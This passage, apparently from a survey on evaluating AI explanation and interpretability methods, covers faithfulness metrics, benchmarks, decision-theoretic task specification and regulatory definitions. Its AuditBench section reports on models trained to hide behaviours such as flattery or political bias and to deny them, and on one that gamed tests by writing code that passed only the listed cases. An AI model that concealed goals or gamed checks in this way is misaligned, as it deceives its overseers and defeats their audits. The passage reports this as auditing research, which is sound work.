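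Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for all linear models. If the tester replaces deleted inputs with zeros, Gradient × Input and three other methods get the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds random noise to the inputs instead, Saliency and a variant of it get the best possible score. They also tested more than 15 methods on a network that classifies photographs, and the deletion rankings changed a great deal depending on how inputs were replaced.

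Insertion rankings were steadier, but because of a flaw in the score. About 80% of an insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still very unlike the network's training photographs, so the score partly reflects how quickly a method makes the picture resemble them again. Replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger pictures, and no existing replacement avoided both leaving information behind and making the picture strange. For most of them, the network assigned an object label with high confidence to a picture made of nothing but the replacement.

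Sometimes an explanation method and the test used to evaluate it are almost the same calculation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) considers Value Zeroing, a method that scores each feature by the effect of setting it to zero. In theory, no other method can beat it on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in the model's predicted probability.

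### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also look right to people without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and complain that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

They imagine a system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

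A hospital that cared only about its doctors' accuracy might be happy with this system, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about whether a model relied on a patient's race. Better decisions therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether it seems faithful can't show this either, because they would already need to understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanations nor answers that people have labelled as correct. If they are right, formal tests can assess faithfulness in a way that experiments with people can't.

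They apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Researchers treated attention, a mechanism that weights the words in a text, as a built-in explanation until others questioned whether the weights were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, so they identified the assumptions behind existing tests. Some tests are based on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method then fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But two programs can give the same answers when one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up the results in a table, and a good explanation should distinguish between them.

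Other tests assume that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it computes them in similar ways, so a small change to the input shouldn't alter the explanation much. The assumption can fail for a decision tree, which may send two nearly identical patients down different branches that end in the same diagnosis.

Deletion tests assume that some inputs matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive if it contains either "great" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. Deleting "great" does not change the rating, so an explanation that highlights only this word fails a deletion test. The same explanation passes a test that keeps "great" and deletes everything else, because the rating is still positive.

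Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse these assumptions. They point out that critics can nearly always find some case in which a method breaks one of them, so a yes-or-no test of faithfulness will nearly always give "no". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and say when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs. A tester would have to know what the explanation is for to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

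### Twelve properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, avoided the argument over terminology by treating "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. They divided explanation quality into twelve properties and collected ways to measure each without users.

| Property | What a good explanation does | One automatic test |
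|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tells the truth about the model | Randomise the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes |
| Completeness | Covers the model's behaviour fully | Keep only the inputs it names and check that the decision stays the same |
| Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs | Compare explanations of two implementations with the same outputs |
| Continuity | Stays similar for similar inputs | Alter the input slightly and compare |
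| Contrastivity | Separates this outcome from others | Check that different outcomes get different explanations |
| Covariate complexity | Uses features people understand | Check whether each feature matches a known concept |
| Compactness | Is short | Count its parts |
| Composition | Has a clear format | Compare generated examples with real ones |
| Confidence | States its uncertainty | Check the accuracy of those estimates |
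| Context | Suits the user's needs | Estimate how hard its advice would be to follow |
| Coherence | Fits what people already believe | Compare it with experts' annotations |
| Controllability | Lets users correct it | Measure the improvement after feedback |

Coherence is close to plausibility, and it can conflict with correctness. If an X-ray model relies on the label printed by a portable machine, a correct heatmap will highlight the label and score badly against radiologists' annotations. Averaging the twelve scores would hide this conflict.

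The review covered 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences. A third offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. Most papers with quantitative results measured only one or two of the properties. Coherence was one of the two properties researchers measured most often, so many of the quantitative results concerned plausibility.

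Nauta and colleagues did not need to distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable", but they needed twelve definitions instead, and some of the tests fit those definitions poorly. For example, testing whether examples are realistic covers only a small part of whether an explanation's format is clear.

### Whether the scores agree

If several scores measure the same property, they should usually favour the same methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises an influential study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who found only weak correlations among popular measures of faithfulness. The method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Some measures also depended heavily on settings whose effects their inventors hadn't documented. A more recent review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports similar conflicts among deletion, insertion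 and two other tests.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think that much of the disagreement among faithfulness measures is legitimate. They rewrote eight measures in a common form, in which each measure selects altered inputs to compare with the original, assesses how the model's output changes for each one, and combines the assessments into a score. The measures differ in these choices because a list of important features has no fixed meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that their importance scores predict how the output will change.

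On this view, faithfulness always means accuracy about the model, but which claim has to be accurate depends on what the explanation is used for.

One example is a lender's notice that gives an applicant two reasons for refusing her credit. In the lender's model, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to her risk only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A game-theoretic method like SHAP assigns 2 of the 4 points to each interacting factor, so the notice lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower her risk by 4 points. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

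Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in others. When two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a single replacement rule.

This account covers feature attributions and selected features, and it explains why two sound measures can disagree. It doesn't justify relying on a measure whose ranking changes because of an undocumented setting. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to check how reliable each measure is before comparing it with others.

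Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, evaluated methods for finding concepts in a language model's internal activity. They measured faithfulness by changing or erasing a concept and recording the effect on the model's output. They measured readability mostly by the similarity in meaning between words associated with a concept. The study used 200 concepts from a small language model, half of them single neurons and half entries from a sparse autoencoder.

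The researchers first repeated each measurement and compared results across different portions of text. Four measures weren't reliable enough, including one in which a language model describes a concept and then uses the description to guess when the concept will be active. The researchers put the remaining measures in a multitrait-multimethod table, which lists the correlation between every pair of measures. Psychologists use these tables to check construct validity. Measures of the same property should correlate more strongly than measures of different properties, even when the measures of different properties share a technique.

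The faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and with the readability measures at between 0 and 0.3. This is reasonable evidence that faithfulness and readability are different things. It is weaker evidence that the faithfulness measures all measure the same thing. Correlations were higher between those that altered the concept in the same way or recorded the same kind of change in output, so some of the 0.5 probably comes from shared technique.

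The words that activate a concept can be easy to summarise even when the words it promotes in the output are not. Measures of these two kinds of readability correlated at less than 0.15.

### Whether the scores agree with people

Li and colleagues also asked three people to rate the same concepts, and the raters agreed well with one another. The best automatic measure of readability had a rank correlation with their ratings of 0.70 for input words and the best one for output words had a correlation of 0.80. These measures seem a fair substitute for raters for sorting through thousands of concepts in a similar model, although Li and colleagues still recommend human evaluation for more rigorous work.

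The results are worse for counterfactual explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard automatic scores with people's ratings and found mostly small correlations that varied between datasets. Combining several scores didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings, and including more scores often made them worse. This counts against using the scores to predict what users will think of an explanation, but has little bearing on whether the scores measure faithfulness, which users can't see.

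Neither study tested whether high-scoring explanations improve decisions, so even the readability measures have support only as a substitute for ratings.

### Checks with randomised models

It should be hard for an explanation to score well when there is nothing to explain. One way to check this is to replace the model's parameters with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned, and see whether the score falls.

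Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model then described what activated each entry in a sample from the autoencoders. It used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages were ones that activated the entry. A high score meant that the model could use the description to judge these words correctly.

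The scores for the normal and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. As a control, the researchers fed a normal model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

The randomised models couldn't predict text, but their autoencoder entries often responded to only one or a few words. An entry that is active only for the word "north" is easy to describe whether or not the model has learned anything about directions. In the normal models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the standard scores didn't reflect this difference.

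Heap and colleagues note that a random network still does some simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and an autoencoder could be describing this computation accurately. The score may therefore be a valid measure of how easy an entry is to describe, but it isn't evidence that the entry represents something the model learned, which is usually what researchers want to know.

Passing the randomisation check proves less than failing it, because an explanation that changes when someone randomises the model depends on the model in some way but could still be wrong.

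### Tests with a known answer

Testers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose workings they know. They might write a simple model by hand, or generate data from a rule and train a network until it follows the rule almost perfectly. They then check whether an explanation method recovers those workings. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this for feature attribution with a collection of small tests, like those programmers use to check software. It argues that without known answers, most scores show only roughly how a method compares with others.

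Knowing the rule doesn't always determine the right explanation. In the suppressor example, people who know the whole model can still disagree about whether the second sensor is important. Training adds another uncertainty, because a network can fit the data almost perfectly using a different rule from the one the tester planted.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined a planted answer with proxy scores in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. The benchmark covers four tasks: working out which person in a sentence receives something, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They tested methods on four ordinary language models and on one they had trained to contain a known circuit, which is a set of a network's components and connections that together carry out a task.

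Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and checking how well the task survives. Mueller and colleagues calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. Suppose m is 0 with everything disabled and 4 for the whole network. A circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit that reaches 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25, because it leaves out components that were getting in the way.

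Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help with the task and for describing what the network does, including its mistakes. A faithfulness score (f) of 1.25 is better than 1 for the first aim but not for the second, so the group split faithfulness into two scores. One rewards high values of f across circuits of many sizes, and the other measures how far f is from 1.

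The table compares some methods on the planted circuit and on GPT-2, an older language model, for the task of identifying the recipient. The first score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The second is the average distance of f from 1.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
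|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Edge activation patching, which changes each connection and measures the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, a fast approximation of this | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations, a more careful approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| UGS, which learns which connections the network can do without | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which compares connected components without changing them | 0.71 | 0.42 |

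Four of these methods did well on the planted circuit, and three also had excellent proxy scores. But the method with the best proxy score was worse than random at finding the planted circuit. Information flow routes found the circuit about as well as EAP but had a poor proxy score. The comparison isn't a clean test of the proxy, because the two sets of scores come from different networks and the researchers used fewer examples for the exact method, which was slow. The mismatches are still a reason to use more than one planted circuit.

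The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing its internal carry value with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 42 to 32. Testers count how often such swaps have the predicted effect.

The most successful method was distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable is by training on examples of these swaps. On the easier science questions, it located the position of the right answer in Google's Gemma-2 model with an average accuracy of 76%. Choosing from the model's ordinary neurons gave 63%, and from sparse autoencoder entries 54%, in line with the autoencoders' poor results in AxBench. In addition problems, no method convincingly found the carried one, which could mean that the methods are weak or that the models add in some other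 way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Combining several methods improved the search for circuits, and more flexible, non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables. The second result calls for some caution because a very flexible method could construct a variable from information that the model never uses in that form.

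### Claims that could turn out to be false

Swapping the carried one tests a specific claim. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want all claims about a model's internals to be testable in this way. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some result would prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that it holds in repeated analyses and on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it; and predictive, meaning that it leads to expectations about what the model will do in new conditions.

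In one example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, and suspects that the model assumes doctors are men. In the training data, however, every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no one can tell which from the data.

The researcher could test the neuron on sentences about a male teacher and a female doctor. If it is active only for the doctor, that supports the suspicion. If it is active only for the teacher, it probably represents gender, and its role in choosing "el" isn't evidence of bias. The researcher has to decide what counts as active and which sentences to use, but doesn't need to define "interpretability", because the claim is about one neuron and either result would be informative.

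Lee and colleagues want to predict such failures before anyone has seen them. If a model's internal representations of gender and profession overlap, a researcher could predict that it will make mistakes about female doctors and write test sentences to check. Lee and colleagues admit that the prediction can only be as accurate as the measure of overlap, and that there are several such measures.

They graded four families of methods by these standards, and none clearly met all three. Attention maps met none of them. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, partly because the entries they find depend on the training text. In one case, an entry linked to refusing harmful requests in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text. The grades are the researchers' judgement of the literature, so they are a rough guide.

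The standards for evaluating explanations aren't interchangeable. Reproducibility, for example, matters only once a claim is specific enough to be wrong. A program that traces the edges in a photograph will produce the same map every time, but the map contains no information about the model that classified the photograph.

### Which proxies to trust

Testing on randomised models is a good way to reject a score or a method, because the tester knows that these models retain nothing they learned. Tests with planted rules can support a method for models that resemble the one with the planted rule. The readability measures that Li and colleagues tested can be trusted to some extent as substitutes for raters. Length is less well supported than its popularity suggests, since the apartment and Airbnb experiments gave mixed results.

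Deletion scores measure exactly how a model's output changes when particular values replace particular inputs, and a tester who wants to know that can use them with confidence. They are harder to justify as general measures of faithfulness. A paper that reports the result simply as "faithfulness" makes the term's definition depend on the choice of replacement values, and nobody has argued for that definition.

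The risk grows when researchers optimise for the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution method that outperformed leading methods on existing scores. Nauta and colleagues nevertheless hope that developers will build measures of explanation quality into training. *Learn to Rank* (2026) already does something similar by training a system to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. The paper openly defines this as its "target notion of attribution quality". Someone who uses the heatmaps to look for a mislabelled X-ray or an unfair loan decision still needs separate evidence that the heatmaps help.

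## How exactly a task must be specified

Testers who compare explanations on a task, instead of defining "interpretability", still have to describe the task. For example, "find out whether a language model learned from toxic comments" doesn't specify what the auditor gets to see, how common such models are, or whether missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. In the 2026 essay *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that gaps like these make it hard to tell what many studies have found. She is replying to supporters of pragmatic and actionable interpretability, who ask researchers for concrete tasks. She argues that decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, already defines exactly what a concrete task is.

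### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply that account to explanations. A revised version, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. They specify a task in five parts:

- The states are the possible answers to whatever the decision-maker is unsure about, such as whether a patient has a disease.
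- The actions are the available choices, such as doing a biopsy or not.
- The signal is everything the decision-maker sees before choosing, including any explanation.
- The scoring rule, u(a, s), gives the score for taking action a when the true state is s.
- The joint distribution, p(v, s), gives the probability that signal v and state s occur together.

The value of an explanation is then the improvement it brings in the expected score.

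Suppose an auditor has to flag language models that learned from toxic comments, and 30% of the models did. Each correct decision scores one point. The signal is an alarm that goes off for 80% of the toxic models (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the clean ones (its specificity). For every 100 models, the joint distribution looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
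| Toxic | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Clean | 7 | 63 | 70 |

An auditor who knows only the 30% figure should never flag anything, and will be right 70% of the time. An ideal auditor who also sees the alarm can do better. After an alarm, the chance that the model is toxic is 24 in 31, or 77%, so she flags it. Without an alarm the chance is 6 in 69, or 9%, so she doesn't. She is right about 24 + 63 = 87 models in 100. In general,

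floor = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

ceiling = Eᵥ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

The floor is the best average score from taking the same action every time. The ceiling is the average score from taking the best action after each signal. The difference between them is the value of information, which here is 17 points. A real auditor who sees the same alarm and scores 75% has gained 5 of those 17 points.

### What the floor and ceiling add

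An ordinary experiment tests only whether an explanation helps. If auditors score 73% without it and 75% with it, it seems to help slightly, but the small gain could mean either that the explanation is poor or that there was little to gain. If the highest achievable score is known to be 87%, the auditors are still 12 points short, so the explanation leaves most of the available information unused.

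Now suppose that only 5% of the models are toxic and the alarm works as before. Among 1,000 models, it goes off for 40 toxic ones and 95 clean ones. Even after an alarm, a model is probably clean, so an ideal auditor who wants to be right as often as possible ignores the alarm and scores 95%. The floor and the ceiling are therefore both 95%. No explanation of the alarm could raise anyone's score above that, so we would learn little about the explanation from an experiment that found no benefit.

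Hullman and colleagues want researchers to do this calculation before they recruit anybody. They also suggest checking how much of the information people already have. In their house-price example, an ideal estimator who learned a house's age, building material and number of bedrooms reduced the average percentage error by 24.2 points. When the estimator already had a person's price estimate, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, because the person's estimate already reflected much of that information. They call this smaller reduction the human-complementary value. Some experimental evidence supports considering it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people improved more with an AI model that had more complementary information.

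The floor isn't necessarily what people score without an explanation. Auditors who flag too many models might score 60% on their own and 80% with an explanation. That 20-point gain is larger than the value of information, because part of it comes from avoiding mistakes that could have been avoided without the explanation. An explanation can also lower real people's scores, but not an ideal auditor's, because she can always ignore what she doesn't need.

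Ceilings are hard to estimate when the signal is an image or a text. Every X-ray in a dataset is different, so a computer could match each one to its diagnosis, and the estimated ceiling would be 100%. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and checking that the result holds on data they set aside. But participants who see the original images may have information that the grouping discarded, so they could in principle beat the estimated ceiling.

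### Two scoring rules in one experiment

Suppose 30% of models are again toxic, but experimenters tell the auditor that missing a toxic model is twenty times as bad as flagging a clean one. She should flag every model, because even a 9% chance of missing a toxic model now outweighs a 91% chance of flagging a clean one. If the experimenters then score her by the percentage of correct decisions, she gets 30%. They might conclude that she is biased towards flagging, even though she followed their instructions.

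This kind of mismatch is common. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to motivate participants and to analyse their answers. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so in only some conditions.

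The apartment-price experiments paid a flat fee, which also counts as a mismatch because it rewards good and bad answers equally. Hullman's essay goes too far in saying that we "can't learn anything" from giving people one decision problem and judging them by another. Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept that a randomised experiment can show that access to an AI system changed people's accuracy. Similarly, the apartment experiments can show that visible coefficients changed people's estimates, though they are weaker evidence that anyone reasoned badly.

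The choice of rule can also change which explanation looks best. In the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts who saw LIME's explanations made the right decision most often, 83.2% of the time. They also lost the most money, 11.6% of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. Analysts who saw only the model's score were right 82.2% of the time and lost 8.9%. The LIME group blocked fewer honest customers but let more fraud through, and the researchers counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the sale and a blocked honest sale as costing 0.8 times its value. The differences between LIME and the model's score alone weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that LIME did harm.

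Asking for probabilities as well as decisions can help explain a low score. After an alarm, our auditor should put the chance of toxicity at 77%. If she says 40%, she may have started from the wrong base rate, misread the signal, or given it too little weight. If she says 77% and still doesn't flag the model, she has the information but isn't acting on it. To encourage honest answers, experimenters can use a proper scoring rule, under which people maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule subtracts (q − s)² from the score, where q is the stated probability and s is 1 if the model is toxic and 0 if it isn't.

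### Whether an explanation can raise the ceiling

Hullman claims that the ceiling is "a property of the task, not the specific method". If she is right, replacing a heatmap with a list of reasons can bring people closer to the ceiling but can't raise it.

Many explanation methods calculate the explanation z from the input x and the model's prediction ŷ, so z = E(ŷ, x). An ideal decision-maker who already has x and ŷ could work out z herself, so seeing it gives her no new information. For example, an ideal loan officer has an application and the model's score, and knows how often applicants with each combination repay. A SHAP chart can't improve her forecast of whether this applicant will repay. It might still help a real loan officer, who hasn't absorbed all that information.

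In the audit, by contrast, the unknown is a fact about the model. Hullman and colleagues tried a version of this task. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly chose which model would respond to each test text. The auditor, a language model, received the text, the response and descriptions of the most important sparse autoencoder entries.

Suppose both models complete "The weather today is" with "sunny", but an entry associated with insults is active only in the toxic one. An auditor can tell the models apart if they see that entry, but not from the text and response alone. Because the explanation depends on which model produced it, it can't be calculated from the text and response. The proof therefore doesn't apply, and the explanation improves the best performance an auditor can achieve.

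The researchers' method of estimating the ceiling wouldn't reveal this. It groups texts only if their responses match and their explanations are similar, so the grouping already includes information from the explanation. The method therefore assumes, and can't test, that the explanation adds no information beyond the input. That assumption is doubtful in this experiment, since random assignment means the auditor can't learn anything from the text alone about which model they are looking at.

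Hullman's essay argues more broadly that explanations are functions of the model, so they can't contain more information than the model does. This works if the ideal auditor has all the model's weights and unlimited computing power, because she could then calculate the internal activity herself. But many real auditors can only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can scrutinize a system much more closely if they have access to its internals or to information about how developers built it. An explanation of the internals can give an auditor without that access information she couldn't otherwise get. A specification therefore has to state what the ideal auditor can see and do, or its ceiling is ambiguous.

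Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee useful information either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, users who rely on these scores can do no better than guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

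For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives 0 points for no income and 10 points for $50,000. Income must get an attribution of 10, whether the score is still rising at $50,000 or peaked at $45,000 and is falling. An applicant can't tell from the 10 whether earning more would help, but could find out by asking for the score at $51,000. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once the task is defined, querying the model many times can beat more complex methods.

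Unlimited computing power is also a strange assumption for a theory meant to help people. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains the same information as the decrypted message but is useless to a reader. They measure information by how much it improves the best prediction from a limited set of predictors. By this measure, processing can create usable information, so one explanation can make better predictions possible than another even when both come from the same data.

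Chen and colleagues similarly simulate users by training a program to answer the user's question from what the explanation would show. They treat the program's accuracy as a measure of how informative the explanation is. People did significantly better with the explanations that scored better in these simulations. A limited ceiling like this is more useful than the ideal one for choosing between explanations, though its usefulness depends on how closely the program's limits resemble a person's.

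### Carrying results to another task

The more exactly a tester specifies a task, the less clear it is that the result applies to other tasks. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how quickly results can change. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

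With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing, tools for examining internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the investigator about 3.5 points worse than chat alone. The investigator, the question and the scoring were the same, but the relationship between the signal and the truth had changed.

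*AuditBench* also shows that a tool can provide the right evidence without improving the result. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. Sparse autoencoders found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, autoencoders helped the investigator detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. With a tool that forced the model to begin its answers in various ways, it succeeded in 15. Since the bias could be found from the model's outputs, the autoencoders' success isn't evidence that they reveal behaviours the investigator couldn't find without them.

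Decision theory offers a partial remedy. By the statistician David Blackwell's criterion, one signal is more informative than another if an ideal decision-maker would do at least as well with it under every scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can check this by varying how sure someone must be before acting. An alarm with a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.95 is at least as good as our original alarm under every rule and at every base rate, and often better.

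Many comparisons have no such winner. An alarm that caught 95% of toxic models but cleared only 70% of clean ones would let the ideal auditor reach 77.5% accuracy instead of 87%. It would still be the better alarm if a miss were twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Blackwell's comparison also doesn't help if an alarm's sensitivity changes with the kind of model, as seems to have happened in *AuditBench*, and it doesn't show which signal real people will use well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline call it "a leap of faith" to go from an experiment to the world.

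### Ends that resist a scoring rule

A scoring rule needs a true state to score against and a settled view of what is good. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. The student might enrol anyway out of indignation. If the score is her chance of regret, the explanation would have made her decision worse. But it would also have changed what she wanted, so nobody could have written her scoring rule beforehand.

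The same reader thought that people deserve explanations out of respect, whatever the effect on the score. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrong. Hullman, Guo and Ustun also accept in their paper that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up. Some of these are cases where Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people most needed explanations, because nobody could fully write down the goal.

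Even when a rule is possible, choosing it requires a value judgement. In an example from the 2025 paper, a doctor loses 100 points for an unnecessary biopsy, none for a biopsy that finds the disease, and 10 for doing no biopsy, whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor following this rule should do a biopsy only when the chance of disease is above 90%, which is far too late for most patients with suspected cancer. This mistake was easy to find because the rule was explicit. An appendix uses a different rule with an adjustable threshold, but decision theory can't determine where the threshold should be. Hullman accepts that choosing a problem remains subjective.

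### Whether a specification is a definition

A full specification defines what counts as doing better at one decision. If testers called the score on that decision "interpretability", they would be repeating Bridgman's mistake, and every new base rate or scoring rule would create a new concept. Hullman and colleagues don't need to call it that. Their specification applies only to the task it describes, whereas a general definition would have to apply to explanations and tasks that nobody has tested. The specification can replace a definition when someone has a particular decision to make, but researchers can't use it to find what successful explanations have in common.

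Some words in the specification still need definitions. In the toxic-data experiment, the researchers could define "toxic" by using a public dataset that already sorted comments into toxic and non-toxic. If the unknown state were whether a loan applicant understands a decision, someone would have to decide what counts as understanding, and the problems of construct validity would return.

How much testers have to specify depends on what they want to claim. To show that an explanation improved decisions, they need a fair comparison and a score that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is in practice. To claim that participants used the explanation badly, they must also have told participants how they would be scored and given them enough information to find the best decision. To blame a disappointing result on the explanation instead of the test, they need an estimate of the joint distribution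 and an account of what an ideal decision-maker would have had access to. A hospital choosing between heatmaps and lists therefore has to specify much less than a researcher who wants to claim that heatmaps don't work.

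## What law, standards and disclosure indices do with the words

Courts and regulators must decide whether a company has met its duties even when nobody agrees on what the words in those duties mean. They have less choice than a researcher, who can make a smaller claim when a task can't be specified exactly. Standards bodies have responded by writing definitions, while lawmakers have mostly described what people should be able to do with the information they receive.

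### Official definitions

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives each of the three words its own meaning. It is a chapter of the voluntary framework for managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published an AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

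| Word | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Defined: how far information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | Defined: appropriate information about the system is available to the relevant stakeholders | Used in binding articles, described only in the preamble |
| Explainability | Defined: a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | Defined: the system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand | Not defined, though Article 86 grants a right to "explanations" |
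| Interpretability | Defined: the meaning of the system's output in light of its intended function | No entry | Not defined, though Article 13 uses the verb "interpret" |

NIST and ISO roughly agree about transparency, but they disagree about which term covers why a system made a decision. In NIST's summary, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why. ISO, in a note in its vocabulary, assigns "why?" to explainability. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of two missed payments, it has provided explainability in ISO's terms and interpretability in NIST's. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed would agree with ISO.

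An earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems defined interpretability as how well someone understands the way the underlying technology works, which is close to what NIST calls explainability. A company that orders an "interpretable" system could therefore receive either reasons for each output or an explanation of how the technology works, depending on which document its supplier follows. The company can prevent this ambiguity by naming the document in the contract.

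NIST adopts ISO definitions for other terms, including accuracy and reliability, but wrote its own for these three words. ISO and the IEC have since published a longer document on explainability and interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), which starts from what different stakeholders want to achieve and describes methods that might suit those aims. As of July 2026, NIST was revising the framework.

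The AI Act's list of definitions includes none of the three words. Recital 27 comes closest to defining one of them. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which guide interpretation but create no duties. This one describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and informing them of other things, such as their rights. The description relies on "explainability", which the Act doesn't define either.

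Elsewhere in the Act, transparency can have a much simpler meaning: disclosing that AI is involved. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. A chatbot clearly labelled as an AI would satisfy the first duty even if nobody understood how it worked. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

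### Duties based on what people can do

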